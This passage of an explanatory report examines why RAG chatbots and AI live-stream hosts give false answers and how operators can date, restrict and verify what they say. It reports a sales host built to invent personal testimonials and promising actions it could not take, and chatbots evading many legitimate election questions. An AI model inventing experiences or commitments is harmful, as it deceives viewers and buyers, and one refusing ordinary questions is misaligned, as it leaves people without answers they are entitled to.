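| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

A single outdated passage more than tripled the rate of false answers in all three models, even though they were also given the correct answer. The effect of passage order varied by model. Putting the newest passage first reduced the large Llama model's rate of false answers to 9.4% but raised Qwen's to 35.9%. A builder who switches models therefore can't assume that the old ordering will still work.

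Later models have the same weakness as these 2024 ones. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and added one outdated document. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the models had no instruction to trust it. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Each model was tested on only about 50 questions, but the effect is too large to be chance.

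Instructing a live host to rely on its documents helps keep it from making things up when the index has a gap, but the instruction also makes an outdated document more dangerous. Builders will probably want it anyway, and the host's accuracy then depends on how well someone maintains the index.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models could infer that a document had expired. They gave the models the same old guidance with two different dates for "today", one before the guidance changed and one after. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt gave the guidance's expiry date, the larger Qwen model chose correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the expiry date was in a sentence or a table. The models chose between two options, which is easier than writing a free answer, but the results are still a good reason to record expiry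 dates in the index.

Asking a model whether a passage is out of date is a weaker safeguard. Ouyang et al. and Ahmed et al. both found that models sometimes identified a passage as outdated and used it anyway.

Outdated answers are hard to find in the logs because the draft matches its outdated source. The first sign may be that the host gives different answers to the same question on the same day, depending on which version of the source the search returned, or that a viewer writes in the chat that a rule changed last week.

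### A false or one-sided source

Some passages were false from the start. They may contain an honest mistake, satire, advertising or propaganda, and some people now publish pages mainly so that chatbots will find them. Hosts that search the open web are the most exposed to such passages. A closed index is safer, but its reliability depends on the people who can add documents to it.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions. In the misleading condition, the experimenters replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixed that passage with four that had no answer. The models could abstain, but, as the title indicates, telling them to abstain did not solve the problem. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* credits Setiawan (2026) with a similar finding for small models: telling them to abstain helps if the passages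 lack the answer, but fails if a passage gives a wrong one. *In RAG We Trust?* suggests this happens because a model that may use only the retrieved passages has nothing to check a false one against.

If the passages disagree, the host at least has a warning, but it also has to determine why they disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) separates conflicts caused by outdated information from those caused by misinformation. Preferring the newest source resolves the first kind but can make the second worse, because a hoax is often newer than the facts it contradicts.

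A source can also skew answers without stating anything false. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied this in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* In the last week of the campaign for Japan's February 2026 Lower House election, they sent 36,300 queries to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each query described an invented voter and asked the model to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties. The profiles varied by gender, region, urban or rural area and, in most cases, an opinion on one issue.

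The models often recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing opinions. When a voter opposed changing the constitution, the party's chance of being recommended rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on this issue.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources available to the models. The Communist Party has an open website that includes its newspaper, *Akahata*, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites in 42% of its responses. In a separate test, models often classified party pages as news media, although *Akahata* looks so much like an ordinary newspaper that it is debatable whether this was a mistake.

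Most of these recommendations were matters of judgement, but one result comes close to a factual error. In a newspaper questionnaire, the Communist Party took no side on strengthening relations with China, while the Social Democrats and the Innovation party were in favour. Yet GPT-5 Mini was 60 points more likely to recommend the Communists to a voter who wanted better relations with China, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 42 points more likely. A host that told viewers the Communists were the best match on this issue would contradict the party's own answer.

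The sources explain only part of the pattern. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), a summary of the study, attributes the results to the sources the models could access. But when Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment after the election with web search turned off, all four models still favoured the Communists for left-wing voters. The effect was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in the other two. The web-only version of Grok drew mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its responses, yet showed one of the strongest effects. Training data may be responsible, perhaps because it includes the same open pages, but the study did not test this.

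The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Grok that differed only in whether they also searched the social network X. Adding X lowered the Communist Party's share of recommendations by 1.0 point and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. So the choice of sources changed the answers, but by much less than the headline result suggests.

An operator can look for this problem by listing the publishers behind each answer. It is a bad sign if most of the passages come from one organisation with a stake in the question, or if several sites use the same wording.

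### A correct passage and a distorted answer

A model can get the answer wrong even when it works from a true and current passage. Leung and colleagues asked a system what sentences two defendants had received. According to the documents, M. Ward received four years and Q. Ruiz five. The system reported Ward's sentence correctly but then merged the two cases, saying that Ruiz could appeal against Ward's sentence within 30 days.

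The system made similar errors with figures and dates. A company had reduced its liabilities by $30 million, but the system added two numbers from the passage and reported $50 million. When asked which of two companies had changed its board first, it chose Green Fields ("in December 2021") over JetWing ("in October 2021"). That answer contradicts itself, and JetWing had actually changed its board in September.

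Leung and colleagues present these as examples from finance and law, so we can't tell from them how common each mistake is. All three questions involved two people or companies, which may be harder because the model has to keep two sets of facts apart. Viewers often ask this kind of question, such as which cream is cheaper or which candidate promised more housing. A host that answers in a sentence or two has little room to state each set of facts separately.

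Checking only whether the answer's words appear in the source can miss these errors. In the Ward and Ruiz answer, both names and the four-year sentence were in the source, but the answer connected them incorrectly. To catch such errors, an operator has to compare whole statements with the source and redo any arithmetic.

### A persona that invites invention

A language model playing a host will readily generate a fictional life story, and Ottilie's makers encouraged this. They trained the model on 1,475 viewer comments, each labelled with the viewer's intent and paired with a suitable reply. For viewers thinking of buying, the reply was meant to combine product knowledge with "personal testimony". Ottilie's stories about dry skin and a boyfriend who bought the face cream were therefore an intended sales technique.

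Chen's scoring rules for the host's accuracy test also say that "invented testimonials" should make a response fail, but the paper presents this answer as a success and does not report its score. Either the annotators passed answers like this one, and the 86% figure is too high, or they failed them, and the host's makers trained it to give answers that break its own accuracy standard.

Responses to hostile comments were the most likely to contain outside claims, at 18%, compared with 11% for product inquiries. Chen attributes this to humour, which sometimes leads the model to make unverified claims. The gap is modest, but an example in the paper shows how such a claim can arise. A viewer called influencer brands scams and accused the host of reading from a script. Ottilie responded as if the viewer had received a faulty product, and promised to contact the brand. Nothing in Chen's description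 suggests that the software could do so, but a viewer might reasonably take the promise as a commitment from the seller.

On Twitch, Ottilie plays an employee whose boss renames products in the middle of the night and threatens to sell her to the company next door. Viewers presumably understand that this is comedy. But Ottilie also explains what the product does in the same voice, so the audience has to work out which statements are serious. Her instructions ban words such as "model" and "output" because they would break character, and a filter blocks any that get through. The filter could also block a useful warning, such as a reminder that a language model wrote the answer and may be wrong.

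Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) warned in *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* that a confident tone and a fluent first-person style make chatbots' false statements more persuasive. A host's persona is designed to strengthen both. The statements to look for in a draft are claims about the host's body, memories and purchases, and promises to do something after the broadcast.

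### Words and numbers lost in speech

The last errors arise after the text is finished. A qualification that fits in brackets or small print on a web page takes time to say aloud. Each of Ottilie's product records includes a disclaimer, but the spoken part of a reply has at most two casual sentences, and the on-screen slogan has 8 to 12 Chinese characters. A claim that a cream may help some people with dry skin could easily lose both "may" and "some".

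Interruptions can have the same effect. When a reply interrupts Ottilie's sales talk on Twitch, the software discards the queued narration. Suppose the host says that a product is free and is about to explain that this applies only to the first month. If a reply cuts in before the explanation, the audience hears a false offer, although the full text was accurate.

Voice software can misread numbers because it has to decide how to say them. "3/4" can mean three quarters, March 4 or 3 April. There is little evidence on how often this goes wrong. Aristombayeva and colleagues removed all digits before calculating their error rates, so those rates don't include misread numbers.

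Synthetic speech can sound acceptable and still depart from the text. In one listening test, a native speaker rated 94% of 120 synthetic Kazakh recordings as mostly intelligible, but all of them differed from the source text in some way, and 38% had major discrepancies. Higher-quality English voices will presumably do much better, but an operator who reads only the drafts will never find this kind of error. Someone has to listen to the recording, or transcribe it and compare the transcript with the draft.

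### Matching the check to the cause

The most direct automatic check compares a draft answer with the passages the search returned. This can catch invented or distorted claims, but not claims taken from a false or outdated passage, because they match the passage. Catching those errors requires outside evidence, which can also be outdated. *CAAFC* (2026) identified 57 cases in AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, where the evidence on file was outdated or lacked context.

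| Cause | Would comparing the draft with its passages catch it? | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard question | No, the passages fit the wrong question | Repeat the key name to the caller, or match it against a list of expected names |
| False premise | Sometimes, if the draft states the premise | Test the viewer's assertion as a separate claim before answering |
| Gap in the index | Yes | Require a supporting passage for each claim, and abstain if there is none |
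| Outdated passage | No | Check the version and expiry date, or consult a current official source |
| False or one-sided source | No | Look for independent confirmation and review who published the passages |
| Distorted answer | Yes, if it compares whole claims | Check who did what and when, and recalculate any totals |
| Invention by the persona | Yes, if it includes first-person claims | Flag personal experiences and promises of action |
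| Error in speech | No, the text may be correct | Write numbers out as words before synthesis, and compare the audio with the draft |

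## Preparing the index and limiting what the host may answer

An operator can deal with many outdated passages, gaps and unreliable sources before the broadcast, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The operator first chooses the sources and records their dates, then prepares answers to likely questions and decides which questions the host should decline. Once the host is on air, the system applies most of this preparation through quick filters and lookups.

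### Choosing the sources

The most cautious choice is a closed archive, which contains only documents that the operator has published or approved. Sveriges Radio, the Swedish public radio broadcaster, launched Nyhetssök ("News Search"), a chatbot with this kind of archive, in February 2025. It answers only from the broadcaster's own journalism and links each answer to its sources (EBU, 2025). The archive goes back to October 2020 and takes in new stories in real time (EBU, *Ask away*, 2025). Nyhetssök replies in writing to one person at a time, so it is not a live host, but a broadcaster's live host would need the same kind of index.

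Nyhetssök runs on Neo, a RAG system developed by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). According to Sébastien Noir in *EBU Neo*, the system first checks whether a request is appropriate and about news, and looks for any time limit in it, such as "this week". It then searches by keyword and by meaning. A grader and a ranker assess the articles it finds, and the language model writes an answer from the best ones. The developers instruct the model to use only those articles and to ignore what it learned in training.

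The published results measure user satisfaction. In one month, users submitted nearly 10,000 queries and gave half of the responses four or five stars. These ratings are little evidence of accuracy, because people who ask a question usually don't know the answer and could rate a fluent falsehood above an honest "I don't know". EBU's public articles about Neo give no error rate. The technical paper on Neo won a prize at a broadcasting conference in 2025, and the chair of the review panel, quoted by EBU (2025), praised its "detailed performance comparisons". A broadcaster considering Neo should ask to see those comparisons.

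A closed archive keeps out most propaganda and satire from elsewhere, but it also limits what the host can answer. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* describes how Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia, tested the *Financial Times* chatbot. The chatbot draws on the newspaper's archive back to 2004, yet it didn't seem able to give the number of cars Tesla sold in 2024. In the same article, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard points out that newspapers write about a government department mostly when something goes wrong, so a chatbot that relies only on those stories may give a skewed picture of the department even if every story is accurate.

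Licensed news covers more topics. NewsGuard credited Alexa+'s clean record partly to licensing deals, but good suppliers don't guarantee accurate answers. ChatEurope, an EU-funded chatbot, draws on journalism from partners including the French, Italian and German news agencies. Soon after its launch in 2025, an article in The Decoder criticised its "outdated and incorrect answers". The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, one of the partners, says in *ChatEurope* that the chatbot has improved a lot since then but gives no figures. Combining archives from several countries also means translating them, and Neo's team is still working on how to detect translations that change a fact.

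The open web offers the widest choice of sources and often the newest information, but the operator can't control what the search finds. GIJN asked chatbots who ordered the assassination of Sir Henry Wilson in London in 1922, which historians still dispute. ChatGPT named Michael Collins as the likely culprit. The *Washington Post*'s chatbot, which uses the newspaper's own reporting, returned an apology that it couldn't generate an answer.

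Web search also favours prominent sites. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on BBC stories and called this a best case because search engines index the BBC so well. A small shop or an independent candidate can't rely on a search engine to find a page that changed an hour ago.

A closed index is usually the better default for a live host with a narrow subject. The audience can't inspect the sources, so someone should inspect them beforehand. If the host needs wider coverage, the operator can add a short list of approved outside sites.

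### Dating every passage

A publication date shows when someone wrote a passage, but the host needs to know whether it is true today. Suppose a shop announces on 1 March that a cream will cost $20 from 3 to 9 March. The record for that passage could have these fields:

| Field | Example | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 March | Shows the age of the text |
| Valid from | 3 March | Hides the passage until the sale starts |
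| Valid until | End of 9 March | Hides the passage when the sale ends |
| Replaces | Record of the normal price | Hides the normal price during the sale |
| Last checked | 3 March, by the shop manager | Prompts a new check after a set time |

The software should filter passages by these dates before the search, because models often use an outdated passage even when they are also given a current one. The filter is a simple date comparison and adds almost no delay.

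Expiry can also leave the host without an answer. When the sale price drops out of the index on 10 March, the host has no price to give unless the normal price returns. Every passage with an end date therefore needs either a replacement or a rule that the host will decline to answer.

Many facts change without warning, so nobody can set an end date for them in advance. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that three AI assistants in the BBC and EBU study still named Pope Francis as the current pope after he died in 2025. An editor who hears such news has to find the affected passages and mark them as replaced. This is easy with the 12 product records in Ottilie's skincare index but impossible by hand in the news collection behind Neo, which holds about 4 million articles and receives 3,000 more a day.

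Neo's developers automated part of the work. According to *Beyond blue links*, a case study from JournalismAI, a project that helps newsrooms use AI, Neo's early answers to questions about Donald Trump could read like a biography when the user wanted the day's headlines. The team added a step that grades articles by freshness when a query implies news. But many users typed only "Donald Trump?", so Neo also had to infer what they wanted or ask them. A host can ask a viewer too, but the show may have moved on before the viewer replies.

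Some facts change too often to belong in an index. Hej Aftonbladet, a chatbot from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, fetches sports results directly from a data service. Martin Schori explains in *What do YOU want to know?* that the software classifies each question and sends it to the right source. A shopping host could do the same with prices and stock levels. The lookup adds some delay, but the host would no longer depend on someone remembering to update a document.

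The operator also has to decide how quickly a change must reach the index, and then check that it does. Rai, a chatbot from the Philippine news site Rappler, draws on more than 400,000 stories and is supposed to add new ones every 15 minutes. For several weeks one July, the update function failed and some of Rai's answers were out of date. Because nothing in an outdated answer reveals such a failure, the operator can add a harmless test passage at regular intervals and have the software search for it and send an alert if it isn't found.

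### A platform that changes six times a day

Takahiro Anno's campaign shows how much the schedule matters. The team kept his platform on GitHub, where people can propose changes to shared files. *Colab Conf* (Shoto, 2025), a software engineer's notes on a talk by Anno, reports that the campaign received more than 100 proposals in 15 days and merged about 85, or nearly six a day. Schneier and Sanders counted 87.

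If the campaign rebuilt the index every night at 3 a.m. (AI Anno's real schedule may have been different), a change the team merged at 10 a.m. would not reach the host for 17 hours. Until then, the host would give the old policy while the campaign's website showed the new one. With changes spread evenly over the day, each would wait 12 hours on average, and the index would typically lack about three of them.

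AI Anno answered about 460 questions a day. If each change altered the correct answer to 1% of questions, a nightly rebuild would produce about

85 changes × 460 questions a day × 0.5 days × 1% ≈ 196 stale answers

over the campaign. Updates every 15 minutes would cut the average wait to seven and a half minutes and the total to about two. The 1% is a guess, and probably too high if many of the changes only improved the wording. But whatever the true percentage, the nightly rebuild would produce 96 times as many stale answers, because there are 96 quarter-hours in a day.

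Rebuilding the index can also preserve an error. If the software adds a document's new version without removing the old one, a search can return either. Campaigns repeat their promises in leaflets, summaries and speeches, so when the team changes a childcare policy in the platform, a leaflet in the same index may still contain the old policy, and the rebuild will include both. Whoever merges a change therefore needs a list of the other documents that mention the policy.

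Updating the index as soon as the team merges a change is safer than waiting for a nightly update. The software should hide the old passages before adding the new one, and the host should not answer questions on that subject in between. The drawback is that the team no longer has a night to notice mistakes, so whoever merges a change should review it knowing that the host will use it to answer the audience a few minutes later.

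### Writing answers in advance

An operator can write and verify answers to questions that viewers often ask before the broadcast begins. The idea is older than today's language models. From 2017 to 2023, the Chilean news project LaBot let readers choose from questions that journalists had anticipated and answered.

*Aftonbladet*'s experience gives a rough idea of what share of questions an operator can anticipate. Its Election Buddy for the 2024 European Parliament election answered more than 150,000 questions. Users wrote 60% of them, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, and presumably clicked on suggestions for the other 40%. Viewers who type into a chat box will match a prepared question less often, but an operator can encourage them to ask one by displaying a few on screen. For Hej Aftonbladet, the newspaper chooses suggestions using Google search trends and editors'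 judgement, and the most popular are about football and celebrity relationships.

Prepared answers are also fast. In Ottilie's laboratory tests, writing, ranking and speaking the answer caused nearly all of the delay. If finding a stored answer took as long as searching the index, a host with recorded answers could start speaking almost at once. Someone could also listen to each recording beforehand and catch misread numbers.

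A stored answer can go out of date. *Automatic detection of cognitive impairment in elderly people using an entertainment chatbot* (2024) describes a Spanish chatbot that saved news items once a day so it could deliver them immediately. A story could therefore be almost a day old. Each prepared answer should be linked to the passages that support it, so the software withdraws the answer when one of them changes or expires.

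To match a new question to a stored one, the software usually converts both into vectors and measures how similar they are. If the best match scores above a threshold, the host gives the stored answer. Otherwise, it searches and drafts an answer as usual. A lower threshold lets the host use stored answers more often but also causes more wrong matches.

Wrong matches happen because a small change in wording can reverse the answer. "Can I return the cream if I've opened it?" and "Can I return the cream if I haven't opened it?" share nearly all their words and would probably have similar vectors. Questions about the deadlines for registering to vote online and by post probably would too. The host could then give a verified answer to the wrong question. A checker that compares the answer with the evidence would miss the error, because every claim in the answer is true.

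The match therefore needs its own check. The software can require the product, place, date and any negative word to agree exactly, however similar the rest of the sentence is. The stored answer can also repeat its subject, as in "If you've opened the jar, you can't return it," so that the viewer can spot a wrong match that a bare "No, you can't" would hide. Before going live, the operator should test each prepared answer with questions that look similar but need a different reply.

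### When the host should decline

The simplest abstention rule excludes whole topics. Noir realised that if EBU simply connected ChatGPT to its website, visitors could ask it how to cook chicken. *Aftonbladet* restricted its Election Buddies to elections and politics, partly because it worried about a screenshot of the chatbot answering "Which party should I vote for?" A classifier can apply such a rule before the search starts, so declining a question takes very little time.

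Limiting the host's topics does not prevent errors within those topics. *Aftonbladet’s Election Buddies chatbots made political news more accessible*, a case study published by the news industry association INMA, says that the chatbots' journalist-checked database eliminated the risk of misinformation. It offers no test to support this, and a model can distort a correct passage. The US election version answered more than 600,000 questions on election day alone, so even a low error rate would have produced many wrong answers.

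Another rule makes the host abstain when the search finds only weak evidence. A grader like Neo's, which assesses whether an article helps to answer the question, is a better safeguard than a minimum relevance score, because a passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer. The grader takes longer, though, if it needs another call to a language model. Rai also abstains when it can't interpret a question with enough confidence, according to Gemma Mendoza, Rappler's head of digital services.

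To set the minimum score, the operator can test the host on a few hundred realistic questions, some with answers in the index and some without. The test should include misspelt and very short questions, since viewers will type them. Raising the minimum will stop more unsupported answers but also block more good ones, so the operator can count both at different minimums and choose a balance.

The third rule limits how old the evidence can be, and the limit should depend on the type of fact. A death toll may need confirmation within the past hour, while a list of ingredients can stand for months and a campaign promise stands until the campaign changes it. When the evidence is a little too old, the host can say when it dates from, such as "At nine this morning", instead of abstaining. The *Washington Post*'s chatbot began an answer about oil prices with "As of now", which doesn't tell a listener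 how recent the information is.

All these rules leave some legitimate questions unanswered, and the few measurements of how often this happens come from older, general chatbots. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023), two European organisations that investigate automated systems, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. The chatbot evaded questions 40% of the time, yet a third of its answers contained factual errors. Evading questions often did not make it reliable, because its safeguards were applied unevenly. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Google's Gemini often declined questions about the 2024 UK election, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them and was fully correct 78% of the time.

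In their accounts of these newsroom chatbots, EBU, Rappler and *Aftonbladet* don't say how often the chatbots decline to answer. An operator should record this figure alongside the error rate, because a host can keep its error rate low by answering only easy questions.

Declining to answer may be less of a problem for a live host than for a text chatbot. A stream usually has more questions than the host can answer, so the software can skip one it can't support and choose another, and most viewers won't notice. The person who asked still gets no answer, so the host could post a short reply in the chat. The skipped questions are also useful to the operator. Noir says that newsrooms can learn from Neo's unanswered questions what their audience wants and their archive lacks. On a long broadcast, an editor could review the skipped questions every hour and add the missing passages.

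### Who controls the index

The person who chooses the documents and the forbidden topics can shape what the audience learns without making the host say anything false. A seller can index the benefits of a cream and leave out the complaints, and a candidate can index a manifesto without an estimate of its cost. Every answer would then be supported by the index, so a checker that uses only that index would approve it.

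A dispute over America.gov shows how abstention rules can raise the same concern. The US government launched this text chatbot on 29 September 2026 to answer questions using official sources, and its answers soon contradicted several of President Trump's claims. According to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale reported answers stating that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025. The next day, Dale wrote that the chatbot no longer answered questions about the election, inflation and many other topics, and that the administration appeared to have changed it.

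Other reports describe a less consistent change. Judd Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices on the first morning, refused it that afternoon, and answered such questions again by the evening. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), confirms that on 30 September the chatbot declined a question about election fraud that it had answered the day before. But AFP also found that the chatbot still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, whereas Dale had reported that it refused to answer on inflation. AFP and Dale may have asked at different times or worded their questions differently.

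The White House told US media that it would keep updating America.gov to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), the White House had already given a similar response on launch day, before Dale reported the refusals, so the statement doesn't explain them. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

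The reports don't establish who changed the chatbot or why, but they suggest that the official data remained available while what the chatbot was allowed to discuss from it changed. An audit of the documents alone would have missed this, so whoever reviews a host's index should also review its list of forbidden topics and ask why each one is there.

Owning a chatbot doesn't guarantee favourable answers. Drew Harwell (2025) reported in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* that in August 2025 the AI search tool on Truth Social, Trump's social network, contradicted him on tariffs and the 2020 election. An owner who wants tighter control has to restrict the chatbot's sources, instructions or topics, and an operator can keep a record of changes to all three.

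That record should give the date of each change and the name of the person who approved it. Publishing it, along with the list of sources, would let journalists and rival campaigns look for omissions. On air, the host can attribute a claim to the campaign, as in "The campaign says this will create 10,000 jobs," so that viewers don't take it as established fact. When the operator has forbidden a topic, the host should say that it isn't allowed to discuss it, because "I don't know" would be false if the answer is in the index.

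## Checking a drafted answer against evidence

Even with a well-kept index, a model can add claims that no passage contains or misstate the passages it retrieved. Checking the draft can catch many of these errors before anyone hears them. Most checks follow the same steps, which are easiest to see in a single answer.

### One answer, step by step

Take the shop whose index gives a sale price of $20 for a cream from 3 to 9 March. Suppose the product record also lists the cream as suitable for dry and normal skin, and doesn't mention fragrance. On 5 March a viewer asks whether the cream is good for dry skin and whether it is still on sale. The model drafts this reply:

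"It's lovely on dry skin. It's fragrance-free, and it's only $20 until the end of the month. I use it every night."

The software first splits the draft into claims. The second sentence contains three claims: the lack of fragrance, the price and the end date. If the software judged the whole sentence at once, it would reject the correct price along with the wrong date.

Next, each claim has to make sense by itself, because a search for evidence that "it" is fragrance-free won't identify the product. The software replaces pronouns with names, and replaces phrases such as "the end of the month" with dates. *SUCEA*, a 2025 fact-checking method, uses a language model for both steps. The paper gives the example of a claim about James VI, which requires separate facts about who he was and how old he was when he took the Scottish throne.

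The software then drops anything that isn't a factual claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a checker which treats everything as verifiable will penalise harmless examples and hypotheticals. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of verifiable claims from an earlier system, which also excludes opinions, advice and personal experiences. "Lovely" is an opinion, so it needs no check. But the definition would also exclude "I use it every night" as a personal experience, so a live host's checker needs an extra rule for first-person claims.

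The checker looks for evidence on each remaining claim, either in the passages the host has already fetched or through a new search. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence in the index | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cream suits dry skin | Suitable for dry and normal skin | Supported | Keep |
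| The cream is fragrance-free | None | Not enough information | Cut |
| The cream costs $20 on 5 March | $20 from 3 to 9 March | Supported | Keep |
| The $20 price lasts until 31 March | Sale ends on 9 March | Contradicted | Correct the date |
| The host uses the cream every night | None possible | Invented | Cut |

The host can now say, "Yes, it suits dry skin, and it's $20 until the ninth of March." The viewer didn't ask about fragrance, so the host can leave it out. If a viewer does ask, the host should abstain on that point. A hedge such as "it may be fragrance-free" would be worse, because listeners would assume the host had some reason to think so. Hedging is appropriate when the evidence supports only a weaker claim, for example that a cream helps some people.

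### WikiChat and the price of checking every claim

*WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known chatbot to work this way, built at Stanford on top of the English Wikipedia. The chatbot searches Wikipedia and summarises the relevant parts of what it finds. Separately, a language model answers from its training, and the software splits that answer into claims, searches for two passages of evidence per claim and keeps only the claims they support. The chatbot then writes a reply from the summaries and the supported claims, and revises it. If it has neither, it says that it isn't sure.

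The figures people often quote for WikiChat come from lecture slides by Lam and Semnani, in *Knowledge Assistants Grounded on Free Text*: 97% accuracy in 40 seconds with GPT-4, and 95% in 5 seconds after distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The measurements in the paper are different:

| Chatbot | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
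| GPT-4 alone | 66.1% | 5.8 |
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 97.3% | 26.6 |
| LLaMA 7B alone | 40.9% | 1.6 |
| WikiChat distilled into LLaMA 7B | 91.1% | 7.6 |

The 95% in the slides seems to be the distilled version's 95.2% score on well-known topics. That version scored 87.1% on obscure topics. A builder should plan for a score of 91% and a response time of seven to eight seconds on an A100 processor.

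These are also rates per claim. The GPT-4 version made 3.6 claims per reply and the distilled version 3.3, so if errors were independent, the share of replies with at least one unsupported claim would be

1 − 0.973^3.6 ≈ 9% for GPT-4

1 − 0.911^3.3 ≈ 26% for the distilled version

About one reply in four from the faster version would contain an unsupported claim. Errors probably cluster in the same replies, which would make the true shares somewhat lower.

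About a third of the claims the models wrote from training failed the check. Searching Wikipedia took about 0.2 seconds per reply, and almost all the rest of the wait came from language models writing text. The distilled version saved time partly by no longer writing out its reasoning before each verdict, with no measurable loss of accuracy. This time saving is useful for live hosts.

Semnani and colleagues also asked 40 people to chat about recent events with either WikiChat or GPT-4. Five complained that WikiChat was slow. Six complained that it had not answered some requests directly, but Wikipedia did not contain the information they wanted. People who talked to GPT-4 often liked false answers without noticing they were false.

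### Small models that compare a claim with a passage

The fastest checkers are small models trained for entailment, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They output a few probabilities instead of writing sentences.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, built a checker for RAG systems. It reads the passages, question and answer together and marks each word of the answer as supported or unsupported. The paper lists an average of 2.1 milliseconds per short input when the model processes eight at once. A live host usually has one draft to check, which takes about 16 milliseconds at the reported speed of 62 single inputs a second. With 24,000 tokens of text, a check takes about 67 milliseconds.

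Either time fits easily into the 415 milliseconds that Ottilie's laboratory version had left. The verifier's accuracy is less impressive. On short documents it reached an F1 of 77%, a score that combines the share of bad answers a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On long documents it caught only 55% of the unsupported material, and its F1 of 50% implies that more than half of its alarms were false. An older type of verifier that reads only the first 8,000 tokens caught 6%. The verifier is therefore better suited to short passages, which a host with product records or brief policy summaries can supply.

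*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that first uses a language model to split the answer into claims. An entailment model then compares each claim with up to 31 pieces of the source: the whole document, its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. A claim's score is the strongest support in any piece minus the strongest contradiction in any piece. If the strongest contradiction of the 31 March date in the shop's record has a probability of 0.95 and the strongest support has a probability of 0.10, the claim scores −0.85. The system flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or below.

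The system is more lenient with additions that the source neither supports nor contradicts. When all the scores are positive, it combines them as

1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

and flags the answer if the result reaches 0.5. Three well-supported claims at 0.9 and one doubtful claim at 0.1 give 1 − (0.9³ × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.48, so the answer would just pass. For a live host it would be safer to set a threshold for each claim.

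HallDetect outperformed other checkers of similar size on three of four tests, but Oukelmoun and colleagues give no timings. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) gives a rough idea of checking speed, though for a different task. On a laptop, checking a claim with a small entailment model and an image captioner took about a quarter as long as drafting it.

### Language models as judges

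The operator can also give a general language model the claim and the evidence, and ask whether the evidence supports the claim. The model needs no special training, and it can handle arguments and unusual wording that confuse a small classifier.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges of 624 claims, each with a cited source and many with planted errors. The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest errors, such as a fact credited to the wrong person, and nearly all the claims that reversed the truth. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the source did support. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

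The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini, used as a judge, wrongly rejected 18% of supported claims and let through about 14% of unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47% and let through about 2%. Their F1 scores were similar, but a host using GPT-5.4-mini would talk more and sometimes be wrong, while one using GPT-OSS-120B would often stay silent. An operator choosing a judge therefore needs both error rates.

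Shiraki, Nishida and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in a test at Toshiba, reported in *一階述語論理を用いたRAGにおけるハルシネーション判定手法の検討*, a Japanese paper on checking RAG answers with formal logic. GPT-4o caught only 36 of 115 ungrounded answers (31%) and raised 4 false alarms on 148 grounded ones (3%). The model is older, but the task was also harder because the judge assessed whole answers at once. The paper's example is a long answer padded with plausible security advice that the documents don't contain, which is harder to spot than a planted wrong date. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) also found that judges were generally weaker than other methods at detecting inserted errors. It recommends having a language model split the text and an entailment model check the pieces.

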